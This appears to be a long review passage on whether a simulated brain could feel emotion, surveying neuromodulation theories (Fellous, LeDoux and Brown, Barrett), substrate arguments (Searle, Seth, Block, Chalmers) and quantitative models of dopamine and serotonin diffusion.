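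### Fellous and emotion as a pattern

Jean-Marc Fellous, a neuroscientist then at the Salk Institute, made the bolder suggestion in *From Human Emotions to Robot Emotions* (2004) that an emotion is a pattern of neuromodulation across the brain, meaning the changing pattern of which receptors are active, where, and how strongly. His argument starts from the failure to find an emotional centre in the brain. The amygdala is important for fear, but so are the hypothalamus, the prefrontal cortex and the brainstem, and all of them have other functions, so a surgeon could not abolish fear alone by removing any set of regions.

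The brain tends to settle into the more stable of these patterns, which Fellous calls attractor states. He thinks words such as "fear" name the ones that people have in common. In the fear pattern, for example, planning areas might become less excitable while signals reach the amygdala more easily. Someone who is a bit angry and a bit depressed may be somewhere between two attractors.

The proposal explains several familiar facts. Emotions outlast their causes because neuromodulation can continue for hours after the neural activity that set it off. A thought can bring on an emotion because the cortex has many connections to the cells that release neuromodulators, whereas the circuit for a simple reflex has none. Emotion affects planning more than reflexes because the regions involved in planning are more open to modulation. The proposal also accounts for serotonin's opposite effects in neighbouring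 regions better than Doya's four quantities do, since a pattern can differ from place to place.

Fellous thinks a robot could have a counterpart to all this. He says its designers should give the whole system a shared way to adjust the many processes that run at once, and let each process influence the adjustments in turn, rather than add an emotion module that calculates how afraid to be. He admits that the suggestion is vague, and says that the methods of the time were too crude to manipulate emotional patterns selectively, because a drug in the bloodstream reaches too many places and a lesion is too imprecise. His theory is a useful way to organise the evidence, but has had little direct testing in the form he gave it.

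Fellous's main argument for robot emotions is an analogy with artificial hearts. Once biologists understood what a heart does, engineers could build one from plastic and metal, and a patient who has one will say that he has a heart. Fellous expects the same for emotion. The analogy assumes that we can specify what emotion does without mentioning the material, as we can with pumping. Fellous grants that simulating a heart is different from being one. A simulated heart moves no blood, unlike an artificial one, but a simulated calculator really does add. The analogy leaves open whether a simulated emotion is more like the simulated heart or the simulated calculator.

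### LeDoux and Brown's higher-order theory

The cognitive account starts from the observation that the brain can respond to danger without the person feeling afraid. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux studied for decades how the amygdala responds to threats, and then argued that those responses are not fear. In *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* (2017), he and the philosopher Richard Brown argue that emotions and ordinary perceptions become conscious in the same way, through cortical networks that support attention and working memory. They say emotions differ from ordinary perceptions in the inputs those networks process.

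LeDoux and Brown argue that emotion requires a representation of the self ("no self, no emotion"). They give the example of a snake at someone's feet. The visual cortex represents the snake, and memory supplies the knowledge that snakes can be dangerous. Working memory combines the two, but the person is not yet aware of the result. The person becomes conscious that there is a dangerous snake when the brain forms a further representation of this combined one. This awareness becomes fear only when the combined representation includes the self, so that the person is aware that the snake may hurt *them*.

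Meanwhile the amygdala makes the body freeze and the heart race. It also activates arousal systems that release neuromodulators over much of the brain, including the cortical networks that produce conscious experience. The chemicals change how those networks operate, and signals from the body help keep the reaction going. The person may notice the freezing and the racing heart, match them to what they have learned about fear since childhood, and so experience the state as fear. This part of the theory draws on the psychologist Stanley Schachter, who with Jerome Singer injected volunteers with adrenaline to see how they would interpret the arousal.

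LeDoux and Brown give several kinds of evidence that threat responses and felt fear can each occur without the other. When experimenters flash a threatening picture too briefly for people to see it, the amygdala and the body respond, but people report no fear, even when asked to examine their feelings carefully. Some people with damage to the visual cortex show the same bodily responses to threats that they say they cannot see. People with a damaged amygdala can still feel afraid. The theory therefore predicts that damage to the circuits beneath the cortex should "mute but not eliminate" fear. Dread of death, or of a meaningless life, may not involve those circuits at all.

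The evidence about the amygdala bears only indirectly on neuromodulators. A person with a damaged amygdala has lost one trigger for releasing noradrenaline, but the locus coeruleus still supplies it to the rest of the brain. Fear in these patients shows that the emotion can survive without that trigger, but not whether it could survive without the chemicals. LeDoux and Brown also say that nobody knows whether fear feels different without the amygdala's contribution.

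Other researchers reject the theory's claim that emotion requires a self. A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* objects that LeDoux and Brown "go too far", since their view makes emotion probably unique to humans and conflicts with Panksepp's evidence of similar emotional circuits in all mammals. The children with almost no cortex whom Merker described are also a problem for the theory. LeDoux and Brown would have to say either that the children's laughter and tears expressed no emotion or that the little cortex they had was enough to produce it.

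### Barrett's constructed emotion

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett also thinks the brain assembles emotions, but she gives the body a larger role. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* describes her theory of constructed emotion, in which the brain uses concepts learned from experience and culture to make sense of sensations from the world and the body. A pounding heart before a speech can become dread or excitement, depending on the concept the brain applies.

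The bodily ingredient is core affect, which *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization* defines as the mental representation of bodily changes, sometimes with pleasure or displeasure and arousal. It is part of how the brain continuously tries to predict and meet the body's needs, and it is present even when the person isn't having an emotion. Barrett thinks the brain makes fear from general-purpose parts that can also make many other things, and that it has no dedicated circuit for fear or anger.

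Arousal chemistry can play two roles in this account. Hormones such as adrenaline change the body, and core affect represents those changes. Neuromodulators may also determine how much weight the brain gives to bodily signals. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, develop this second idea in a closely related theory, where neuromodulation sets the precision of bodily signals, as in Solms's theory. A brain that gave these signals too little weight would keep predicting a calm body while the heart pounded.

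*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that Barrett's emphasis on the body conflicts with the evidence and that she leaves out rewards and punishments, which it treats as the basis of emotion. If this is right, dopamine's role in learning about reward matters more to emotion than Barrett allows.

### Predictions for a simulation

Neither account requires the molecules themselves, so both allow a digital simulation to have emotions in principle. They differ over a simulation that also leaves out the molecules' effects on neurons.

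On the control account, the simulation would still have values for γ, β and α, but could not adjust them to changing circumstances. It might learn about a sudden danger at a rate suited to calm conditions. If β was low when the modeller fixed it, the simulated person would keep wavering between fighting and fleeing even when one was clearly better. Losing dopamine's error signal, δ, would do more damage. Without δ in the update rule, V never changes, so the simulation would keep its old preferences and acquire no new ones. Doya's 1999 formulas also use δ to choose between actions, so if it were zero for every option, the simulation would choose at random.

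A modeller could repair this by adding variables that change when the chemicals would have changed. Ordinary neural activity may even do some of what those variables would do. OIST's chapter describes a network trained on tasks in which the probability of reward varied. After training, it adapted to new probabilities while its connection weights stayed fixed, because the activity of its units changed with them. But the training had prepared the network to do this. A human brain develops with neuromodulators present, so there is no particular reason to expect its wiring to include a backup for when they are absent.

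On the cognitive account, emotion would change but probably would not disappear. A simulated person who learned that a friend had died could still understand the loss and represent it as their own, which on LeDoux and Brown's theory should be enough for a kind of grief. It might be weaker than ordinary grief, because there would be no neuromodulators to change how the whole cortex operates. A fright might pass quickly, since part of the loop that normally sustains it would be missing. Fear of death should survive better than fear of a snake. If Barrett is right, weakened core affect would dull every emotion.

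The prediction that emotion would be thinner depends on the cortical networks still working. Working memory in the prefrontal cortex needs suitable levels of dopamine and noradrenaline. A simulation with its settings fixed at ordinary waking values might have adequate working memory, but one based on neurons severely depleted of these chemicals might not. If working memory failed, LeDoux and Brown's theory would predict the loss of conscious emotion, along with much other conscious experience.

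### Whether a control variable has to be felt

An obvious objection to the control account is that a system can adjust itself without feeling anything. Lee and colleagues' program changes its learning rate when outcomes are unexpected, and few people would call it anxious. The same thing happens in humans. *Amygdala Response to Emotional Stimuli without Awareness* reports that people respond coherently to emotional stimuli they have not consciously perceived, and that some bodily responses are stronger without awareness than with it. Fellous concedes the point. He defines feelings as a subclass of emotions that may involve consciousness and treats them as part of the mind-body problem. He confines his argument to what emotions do, so his robot could have everything he calls an emotion and still feel nothing.

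Functionalists can reply that a feeling consists in a whole set of causal relations, so their view doesn't imply that every control variable is felt. Fear in a person captures attention, changes what seems worth doing, brings back certain memories, and is available to think and talk about. A change in one program's learning rate does almost none of this, so functionalists would say the objection shows only that a small part of fear is not fear. If a simulation reproduced all of those relations, they would say that it was afraid.

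Functionalists can also point out that the objection applies equally to the chemicals. Dopamine concentration is a control variable too, and the dopamine in the retina presumably isn't felt. If a number in a computer needs something more to become part of a feeling, so does a molecule in a brain. Functionalists also argue for their view with a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace a person's neurons.

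This reply is good as far as it goes, but functionalists still have to say which relations are sufficient. LeDoux and Brown offer an answer, but it faces an objection similar to one raised in a review of LeDoux's later book, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, that representing one's own mental states could simply be more thinking, so it is unclear why it should amount to consciousness. Functionalists also disagree about how much detail a simulation needs. If fear requires only the broad relations between attention, memory and action, a fairly crude substitute for noradrenaline might be enough. If it requires the fine pattern that Fellous describes, the substitute would have to match noradrenaline's effects in each region at each moment.

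## The view that simulated chemistry would not produce feeling

Several philosophers and neuroscientists think a computer could track every molecule of dopamine in a simulated brain, from release to uptake, and still might not produce feeling, because it would contain no dopamine and no living cells. Functionalists would expect that much detail to be more than enough. Damasio leans toward the critics' view. *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious* quotes him describing the idea that minds don't depend on the material that supports them as a "bizarre consequence" of the success of computer science. The critics disagree about what the computer would lack. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains that it isn't always clear which property of animals they have in mind, or why it matters.

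### Searle on causal powers

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, held that brains cause consciousness through their biology, and that a simulation of a process lacks the causal powers of the process itself. A simulated stomach, for example, does not digest food. On this view, a program could calculate everything that happens in a frightened brain without producing fear.

Searle thought consciousness was a natural phenomenon. According to Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, he compared it to the solidity of a rock, which no single molecule has and which results from how the molecules interact. A computer can calculate how those molecules hold together without producing anything solid.

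One reply is that simulated rain would wet a simulated person. Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, answers that this reply assumes what it needs to prove. The simulated rain changes some of the numbers that represent the person, but whether anyone feels wet depends on whether computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute.

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, draws a contrast like the earlier one between a simulated heart and a simulated calculator. In a 2026 interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, he says a machine could carry out the computations that describe freezing without any liquid turning solid, but a machine that carried out the computations involved in reasoning would arguably be reasoning. He thinks nobody knows whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning, so Searle's examples don't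 show that fear is more like rain than arithmetic.

If Searle is right, adding neuromodulators to a simulation of the brain's wiring would make it a better model of an emotional brain, but no closer to feeling emotion.

### Seth on living matter

Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, suggests that the simulation would not feel because it would not be alive. He defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He calls this view biological naturalism, a term he takes from Searle but uses in a different sense.

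Like Solms, he starts from the brain's predictions about the body, which he contrasts with its predictions about the outside world. We see objects in places because visual predictions serve to work out what is in front of us, while emotions feel good or bad because bodily predictions serve to keep us alive.

Solms thinks a suitable program could do this too. Seth doubts it, because regulation in an animal extends to individual cells. He cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which found that some of a neuron's impulses protect it from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. An impulse can therefore help keep the neuron alive as well as signal to other neurons. Living things also continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries, a process called autopoiesis. A computer that simulates the repair of a membrane doesn't rebuild itself by doing so.

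Seth goes further and suggests that the prediction error in the free energy principle and the energy that drives metabolism are in some physical sense the same thing. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute what this equivalence means.

This account plausibly explains why feelings have so much to do with survival, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that only living things can feel. Flight first evolved in animals with muscles, yet aeroplanes fly without them. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes the related point that the physical difference between a simulated bodily process and a real one doesn't by itself show that biology is necessary. Seth says that his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon.

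He also distinguishes two ways feeling could depend on its material. Feeling might require functions that only some materials can perform. His candidates include continuous electromagnetic fields, fine-grained timing and freely diffusing transmitters. Or it might require something defined by its material, as metabolism is. An artificial brain with real chemicals diffusing through real fluid could meet the first requirement without being alive, but it would not meet the second, however good its chemistry was.

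### Block on electrochemical signals

Block's 2025 article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* relies on a distinction between a role and its realizer, the thing that performs it. Adding two numbers is a role, and gears, relays and transistors are different realizers that can perform it. Most theories of consciousness concern roles. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when it is available across the brain. In *Theories of Consciousness*, Block observes that nothing in this theory requires the electrochemical signals that real neurons use. He thinks the realizer might matter as well.

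His main candidate is the way a signal keeps changing from electrical to chemical and back as it passes between neurons. In the interview with Carroll, he points out that comb jellies have, at least at one stage, a purely electrical nervous system, and that their line never led to more complex animals. The animals that seem most likely to be conscious all descend from the electrochemical line. He calls the idea "really just a speculation" and puts the chance that consciousness depends on something beneath the computation at 50%.

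The evidence from comb jellies is thin. Block admits that biologists' views about the earliest animals are changing. Even if his history is right, chemical synapses may simply have allowed better learning and more flexible behaviour, and a simulation could reproduce both. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) reports that Block considers learning and inhibition as possible advantages of chemical signalling, but concedes that electrical synapses can also inhibit.

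Block doesn't insist on particular chemicals. He thinks neurons built with different ions might be conscious, as long as the mechanism was similar. This makes his position less arbitrary, but it also raises SelfAwarePatterns' question of why another mechanism with the same effects couldn't do as well, since transmitters work through the responses of the neurons that receive them. Block can reply that effects on other neurons may not be all that matters, but he has not yet explained what else the chemistry contributes.

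His suggestion applies to fast synapses as well as neuromodulators, because both are electrochemical. A physical device with real glutamate and no dopamine might therefore have what he is looking for, while a digital simulation with perfectly simulated dopamine would not.

### Milinkovic and Aru on continuous computation

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru hold that the brain computes but that its computation can't be separated from its material, a view they call biological computationalism. According to a summary on the blog New Savanna (2025), they argue that the brain's discrete electrical impulses occur within continuous chemical and electrical fields, that processes at different scales are too intertwined to separate, and that energy limits shape what the brain computes.

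Milinkovic and Aru think the brain, unlike an ordinary computer, has no program that could run on a different machine. In their view, voltages, flowing ions and diffusing chemicals do the computing themselves. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* quotes their line "the substrate is the algorithm". Milinkovic told The Brighter Side of News, in *Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines*, that synthetic consciousness, if it is possible, will need new forms of hardware. This view is less restrictive than the strongest form of Seth's because it allows that a machine that isn't alive could be conscious.

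A digital computer can approximate continuous change by taking small steps, which weakens the argument from continuity. Suppose the brain clears a modulator at a steady proportional rate, so that 36.8% of it remains after one second. A model that updates ten times a second gives 34.9%, and one that updates a hundred times a second gives 36.6%.

Real concentrations fluctuate because molecules move at random. If a small region contains 100 molecules on average, the number at any moment will typically be off by about ten, or 10%. An error of a fifth of a percentage point is much smaller. If feeling needed greater precision, the brain's own noise would disrupt it. Small errors can still build up until the simulation and the original brain are doing different things, but random fluctuations could also have made the original do something different.

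The critics have a better argument based on timing. Seth points out that standard computation depends only on the order of the steps. A computer could stop for a year during a simulated fright and then continue to the same result, which no living brain could do. Functionalists would say that the simulated person wouldn't notice the gap, but someone who thinks experience is a process in real time has some reason to disagree.

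### The level of detail

A simulation might also lack feeling simply because it left something out. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), doubts that copying someone's connectome would copy their mind. The connectome omits neuromodulators and hormones, yet drugs can rapidly make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing the connectome.

Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. One is the biological theory, on which consciousness requires the brain's own machinery. The other is "subneural functionalism", on which consciousness depends on functions below the level of whole neurons, perhaps far below. A simulation could still feel if the second option is right. But brain emulation was attractive because engineers might copy a mind without understanding all of its chemistry, and they would not be able to build a copy that had to match the brain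 molecule by molecule for a very long time.

He also suspects that an upload without feeling would be useless as a thinker. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without valence might want nothing and have no reason to work on any problem. It might not even have beliefs, since on many theories a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. This part of the argument is less secure, because Lee and colleagues' slot-machine program pursues reward and nobody has shown that it feels anything.

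Logan Thrasher Collins made a similar argument about detail at a Stockholm workshop on brain emulation in January 2025. In his note on the slides, *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation*, he says that processes beyond the usual electrical activity of neurons may noticeably affect the computations behind experience, and that these processes operate over timescales from milliseconds to years. A model that matched a brain for ten seconds could therefore fail to reproduce that brain's moods over a month.

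Daniel Dennett, one of the best-known functionalists, accepted in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that the brain's modulators make its material important. But he thought the reason was historical, since a nervous system has to work with the body it controls, and that body already uses particular molecules as signals.

These arguments are about fidelity, or how closely a model has to match the brain. If dopamine changes what a brain computes, the modeller should include that change. Searle's argument is about substrate, and on his view no amount of extra detail would make a simulation feel.

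Seth describes a way to investigate how much detail a simulation needs. A description is closed at a given level if knowing what happens at finer levels doesn't improve its predictions. In the simplified neuron from earlier, the same input produced a different output when the gain changed, so a description of only the wiring, the threshold and the input isn't closed. Adding the gain closes it. If knowing the position of each dopamine molecule then didn't improve the predictions, a modeller could leave out the molecules and keep their effect.

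Engineers design computers to have this kind of closure, so a programmer can ignore the transistors. Brains evolved without any need to keep the levels separate, and Seth thinks they may lack closure partly or entirely. If so, there would be no level at which a simulation could cleanly leave out the chemistry, and including more of it would take enormous computing power. Whether a simulation that did include it would feel anything would remain an open question.

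### Replacing the chemistry piece by piece

The best-known argument that the substrate doesn't matter involves replacing the brain gradually. Shores recounts an early version by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a surgeon operates on an awake patient. A computer learns to imitate a thin layer of the brain and temporarily takes over from it. If the patient notices no change, the surgeon removes that layer and moves on to the next.

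The philosopher David Chalmers developed the argument in 1995. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A silicon part replaces one neuron and produces the same outputs as the neuron would have, whatever its inputs.
2. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person behaves and talks as before.
3. The same holds after every further replacement, until the whole brain is silicon.
4. If silicon can't support feeling, the person's feelings must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way.
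5. A sudden loss would mean that a single neuron made all the difference. Gradual fading would mean that someone with hardly any fear left went on sincerely reporting terror.
6. Both seem unlikely, so the feelings probably survive.

A silicon neuron that used only electrical impulses could not replace a biological one, because it would neither release neuromodulators nor respond to them. The argument therefore has to cover the fluid between the cells. Suppose that the silicon parts at first release real dopamine and carry real receptors. Engineers then remove the dopamine. Each part now sends a computer data on what it would have released, and the computer calculates how much would have reached each receptor, and when. The receiving parts change their gain, threshold and synaptic strengths exactly as they would have with dopamine. The engineers do the same for serotonin, the opioids and the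 hormones. Every impulse still occurs when it would have occurred, and a grieving person still reports grief.

In another version, all the neurons stay alive, but engineers fit each dopamine receptor with a tiny device that activates it whenever dopamine would have, and then remove the dopamine. This is a more direct test of whether neuromodulators matter in themselves. The brain still consists of living cells that maintain themselves, so Seth's view gives no clear reason to expect a loss of feeling. Block's view doesn't either, because the brain's fast synapses still turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Someone would have to conclude that some feeling would fade only if they think dopamine itself, or its passage through the fluid, is part of feeling.

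Morphine is a very different molecule from the brain's own opioid peptides, but it activates some of the same receptors, and people who take it feel relief. This suggests that the exact molecule isn't essential to the feeling, though morphine still acts on living tissue.

### What a critic has to deny

A critic can resist the conclusion by denying that the replacement parts are possible. Seth reports that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith does so, arguing that as silicon replaced living cells, differences in metabolism, electromagnetic fields and timing would change the brain's activity and eventually the person's behaviour, and there would be no reason to expect the same feelings. In a later paper, Godfrey-Smith (2023) says that an artificial system would need different hardware to be even as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly.

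The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes. A silicon brain would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at an unmanageable number of places. Seth adds that dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas, so the same difficulty affects the extended argument.

These are good reasons to think that nobody will ever perform the operation. They are weaker against a simulation that models every molecule, because it has, by assumption, already done the calculation that Cao thinks is infeasible. Seth replies that we learn little about the real world by imagining things the laws of nature may rule out. That is reasonable, but it also counts against anyone who confidently says that a perfect simulation would feel nothing.

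Block instead objects that the argument begs the question. If feeling depends on the substrate, then replacing the substrate changes the feeling, whatever the person says. Seth adds that people can miss changes in their own experience. But overlooking a gradual change in a picture is a much smaller mistake than the one in Chalmers's story, where the person would go on describing a grief that had entirely gone.

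Block's position is consistent, but it means he can't use people's reports of their feelings to find out which mechanism matters, because a perfect substitute for that mechanism would leave the reports unchanged. He can still trust what living people say about their feelings, since their brains all use much the same mechanisms.

A critic could also accept that the silicon brain feels but deny that a program does. The silicon parts act on one another directly, whereas a simulation on an ordinary computer represents neurons as numbers in memory. Seth cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who observes that a bucket of water might briefly match the organisation of a brain if someone divided the water into the right parts. To exclude the bucket, Shiller proposes conditions including that the parts of a mind must play their roles through their own causal powers. He doubts that current neural network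 models meet these conditions. Functionalists can answer that the stored numbers correspond to physical states that cause later ones. This dispute is about computers and would remain even if the brain had no neuromodulators.

Functionalists think leaving out the molecules or their spread matters only if it changes neural activity. Searle and Seth think something would probably be missing even if the activity were identical, and Block thinks something might be. But they are concerned with living tissue or electrochemical signalling in general, and dopamine has no special role in either. A critic who thinks neuromodulators matter in themselves has to explain what they contribute to feeling apart from their effects on neurons.

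## How far the chemicals spread, and whether a simulation needs the spread

The physics of diffusion and recent imaging both count against the idea that most neuromodulators, such as serotonin and dopamine, spread throughout the brain and give it a mood. The case of peptides is less clear. This matters for simulation because spread might contribute something beyond a neuromodulator's effects on individual neurons. If it did, a simulation made of point-to-point links would lack that contribution, however many links it had.

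### Three routes to a wide effect

Serotonin affects most of the brain chiefly because the neurons that release it have branches almost everywhere. In *Extrasynaptic Communication*, De-Miguel, Leon-Pinzon and colleagues (2021) estimate that a human has about 235,000 serotonin neurons, with fibres running throughout the central nervous system. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so about one in 370,000 releases serotonin. Swellings along the fibres, called varicosities, can release the chemical. Dopamine fibres are so dense in the striatum that they occupy about 3% of its volume, according to Özçete and colleagues. Because this kind of reach comes from wiring, a complete connectome would include the fibres, even if the simulation ignored what they release.

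After a varicosity releases a chemical, the molecules diffuse, moving at random and gradually thinning out. Moving fluids can also carry chemicals. The blood carries hormones, and the cerebrospinal fluid, which fills the brain's cavities and surrounds the brain, carries some peptides.

The same neurons can use more than one of these routes. When two lobsters fight, certain neurons release serotonin both inside the nerve cord and into the blood. In the nerve cord it makes central neurons fire more easily, and in the blood it strengthens the heartbeat and muscle contractions. De-Miguel and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers depleted the serotonin neurons with a toxin. The lobsters still fought, but serotonin no longer adjusted how hard or how long.

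### How far dopamine diffuses

Dopamine is the best place to start because modellers have good estimates of how fast it moves and how fast the brain removes it. Proteins called transporters, mostly on the dopamine fibres themselves, pump it back into the cells that released it. The concentration C at any point then follows

∂C/∂t = D∇²C − kC + release

The left side is how fast the concentration changes. The term ∇²C measures how the concentration at a point differs from that around it, so dopamine flows from areas of higher concentration to lower. The diffusion coefficient, D, determines how quickly it spreads, and k is the rate of uptake.

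Ejdrup, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum*, use a D of 763 square micrometres per second for open liquid. In the brain, molecules have to find their way around cells, so they divide this by the square of 1.54, a measure of how winding the path is. The result is about 322. Transporters remove dopamine at a rate of

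V_max × C / (K_m + C)

where V_max is their top speed and K_m is the concentration at which they work at half that speed. At low concentrations this is close to (V_max/K_m) × C, so k is V_max/K_m. Modellers of the striatum have used a V_max of 4.1 micromolar per second and a K_m of 0.21 micromolar, which makes k about 20 per second.

With D rounded to 300, these values give a length constant:

L = √(D/k) = √(300/20) ≈ 4 micrometres

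The length constant, L, describes how dopamine concentration falls with distance from a point that releases it steadily. At distance r, the concentration is proportional to (1/r) × exp(−r/L). At 4 micrometres from the source, it is about 12% of the concentration at 1 micrometre. At 20 micrometres, about the width of a large cell body, it is less than 0.05% of the concentration at 1 micrometre.

The time a molecule needs to wander a given distance rises with the square of that distance, roughly as t = distance²/6D. For D = 300 this gives:

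| Distance | Typical time |
|---|---|
| 4 micrometres | 9 milliseconds |
| 1 millimetre | 9 minutes |
| 10 centimetres | 2 months |

Transporters remove half of the dopamine every 35 milliseconds, so essentially none would survive a 9-minute journey. Serotonin and noradrenaline, which are monoamines like dopamine, are taken up at different rates, but they would also be removed before they could diffuse that far. Diffusion alone therefore can't spread a monoamine signal through the whole brain.

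Neurons release dopamine in packets. Rice and Cragg (2008), in *Dopamine Spillover after Quantal Release*, calculated that one packet can activate receptors up to about 2 micrometres away if they need a lot of dopamine, and 7 to 8 micrometres away if they need little. Spheres with these radii contain between tens and thousands of synapses. The distances were much the same in the substantia nigra, a midbrain region where transporters take up dopamine 200 times more slowly than in the striatum, because a packet spreading in three dimensions becomes dilute before transporters can remove much of it. If uptake is ignored, the peak concentration falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. A packet of 3,000 molecules would produce a peak of about 1.7 micromolar at 1 micrometre, 0.2 at 2 micrometres and 0.03 at 4.

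These distances depend on how many molecules the packet contains. Wiencke, Horstmann and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine release, diffusion and uptake*, released 3,000 molecules in their model, a third of the number that Rice and Cragg had used, and found that dopamine reached a concentration of 0.1 micromolar only within 2.3 to 2.8 micrometres of the release site. Neighbouring dopamine synapses are about 4 micrometres apart. They conclude that a synapse can't detect release from one neighbour but can detect many neighbours releasing dopamine together. Yet more than 97% of the molecules in their model left the synaptic gap within a quarter of a millisecond, and even very strong uptake beside the gap didn't prevent this.

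A much larger release can reach further. De-Miguel and colleagues estimate that a burst of ten impulses makes one large leech neuron release about 3.6 billion molecules of serotonin from its cell body over several minutes, but only about 280,000 from the fast vesicles at its synapses. Human neurons may not release as much, but 4 micrometres is not a fixed limit.

### Many sites at once

Ejdrup and colleagues modelled a cube of striatum 100 micrometres on each side, with about 40,000 release sites belonging to 150 neurons that fired four times a second. In the upper (dorsal) striatum, dopamine formed separate hot spots with hardly any dopamine between them. In the lower (ventral) striatum, which has more to do with motivation, dopamine was above 10 nanomolar everywhere. The release sites were nearly as dense in both parts, but the ventral transporters had only a third of the capacity. The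 formula above gives a length constant of about 3.4 micrometres in the dorsal striatum and 5.8 in the ventral striatum, a modest difference that was enough to make the ventral hot spots merge.

So there may be a diffuse background of dopamine in the ventral striatum, although it is maintained by thousands of local releases rather than drifting in from elsewhere. Özçete and colleagues are sceptical about constant background levels in general. They point out that a probe that collects fluid from a large area over a long time will show a steady level even if the concentration beside any one receptor fluctuates sharply.

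Bursts of firing also spread dopamine farther. Ejdrup and colleagues made all the release sites in a small block of dorsal striatum fire together. Three impulses at 10 per second produced no significant spillover. Six impulses at 20 per second overwhelmed the transporters, and the region with more than 100 nanomolar dopamine grew to ten times the size of the block. How far dopamine travels therefore depends on how the neurons are firing, so a modeller can't use a fixed radius around each release site.

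### The measured spread

Until recently nobody could watch these chemicals spread from a single release site. Zheng, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Optical insights into spatial precision and release heterogeneity of neuromodulatory transmission*, used a virus to make neurons produce a sensor protein that brightens when a particular chemical binds to it. They worked mainly with slices of mouse and rat brain, and also serotonin neurons grown from human skin cells. They stimulated nearby fibres weakly, typically with 20 pulses in just over a second, and filmed the surface of the cell. Microscopes blur small spots, so the team measured the blur with fluorescent beads and corrected for it. Then they fitted an exponential curve to the brightness around each isolated spot.

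The resulting constant, the distance over which the signal falls to 37% of its value, was similar for every neuromodulator tested: 0.73 micrometres for dopamine, 0.67 for noradrenaline, 0.68 for acetylcholine and 0.75 for histamine. Serotonin averaged about 0.7 across mouse, rat and human neurons. The peptides oxytocin and orexin gave 0.78 and 0.68. Glutamate gave 0.57, so by this measure oxytocin spread only about a third further. Serotonin puffed from a pipette lit up the same cells more evenly, so the spots weren't caused by the sensor's placement.

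Earlier work on acetylcholine found a similar length constant. *Striatal Cholinergic Signaling in Time and Space* reports a value of about 1 micrometre in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus.

These figures are much smaller than Rice and Cragg's 2 to 8 micrometres because Zheng and colleagues measured how steeply the signal falls, while Rice and Cragg calculated where it becomes too weak to matter. The concentration near the release site is so high that it can drop a long way and still activate a receptor. Suppose it is 10 micromolar at the centre and falls exponentially with a length constant of 0.75 micrometres. At 4 micrometres, 48 nanomolar would remain, which would activate a receptor that responds to 10 nanomolar but not one that needs 1 micromolar. We would also expect dilution to produce a fall about this steep. If the concentration falls eightfold between 1 and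 2 micrometres, an exponential curve fitted to that stretch has a length constant of about 0.5 micrometres.

The imaging probably also misses some of the spread. One packet of serotonin brightened the sensor by only about 0.4%, so the faint outer edge would be hard to tell from noise. Zheng and colleagues say that light from different depths in their thick slices may overlap and make the spread look smaller than it is. They also used weak stimulation, and they report that in earlier work on serotonin, the pattern of firing and the transporters determined whether the signal stayed local or spilled over.

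*Genetically encoded sensors enable micro- and nano-scopic decoding of transmission* argues that the theory of volume transmission rests mainly on the untested assumption that chemicals released by neurons behave like those that experimenters add. This is a fair criticism of the larger distance estimates, but the theory also rests on anatomy, since most varicosities that release monoamines form no synapse. Even 0.75 micrometres is many times the width of a synaptic gap, so a chemical that travels that far can still reach receptors outside the synapse.

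### Where the receptors are

The effect of a release depends on how close the receptors are, but the evidence on this is poor. Özçete and colleagues report that only about a quarter of dopamine varicosities have the machinery to release dopamine quickly, and that about 1% form synapses. Nobody has measured how far these release sites are from the receptors, but indirect evidence suggests that some are close. In brain slices, D2 dopamine receptors produce a response within tens of milliseconds, and experimenters need a brief dose of about 100 micromolar to imitate it. Dopamine reaches that concentration only very near a release site.

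Serotonin is more puzzling. In one part of the rat cortex, the average distance from a varicosity to one common type of serotonin receptor is about 8 micrometres. If the signal kept falling at the rate Zheng and colleagues measured, it would have about one fifty-thousandth of its original strength at that distance. Perhaps these receptors respond only when many fibres release serotonin together, or serotonin spreads further than the imaging shows. The transporters are on the serotonin fibres, which are sparser than dopamine fibres, so escaping molecules are less likely to meet one.

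A simulation that linked each varicosity only to the cells it touches would leave out most of these receptors, while one that spread serotonin evenly over the whole cortex would activate too many of them at once. The correct spread is somewhere in between, but a modeller would currently have to guess it.

### Oxytocin and the longer routes

The case for long-range action is stronger for peptides than for monoamines. Özçete and colleagues say that the fibres that release a peptide are often millimetres away from its receptors. Enzymes in the surrounding fluid break peptides down, and neurons don't rapidly take them back up as they do dopamine.

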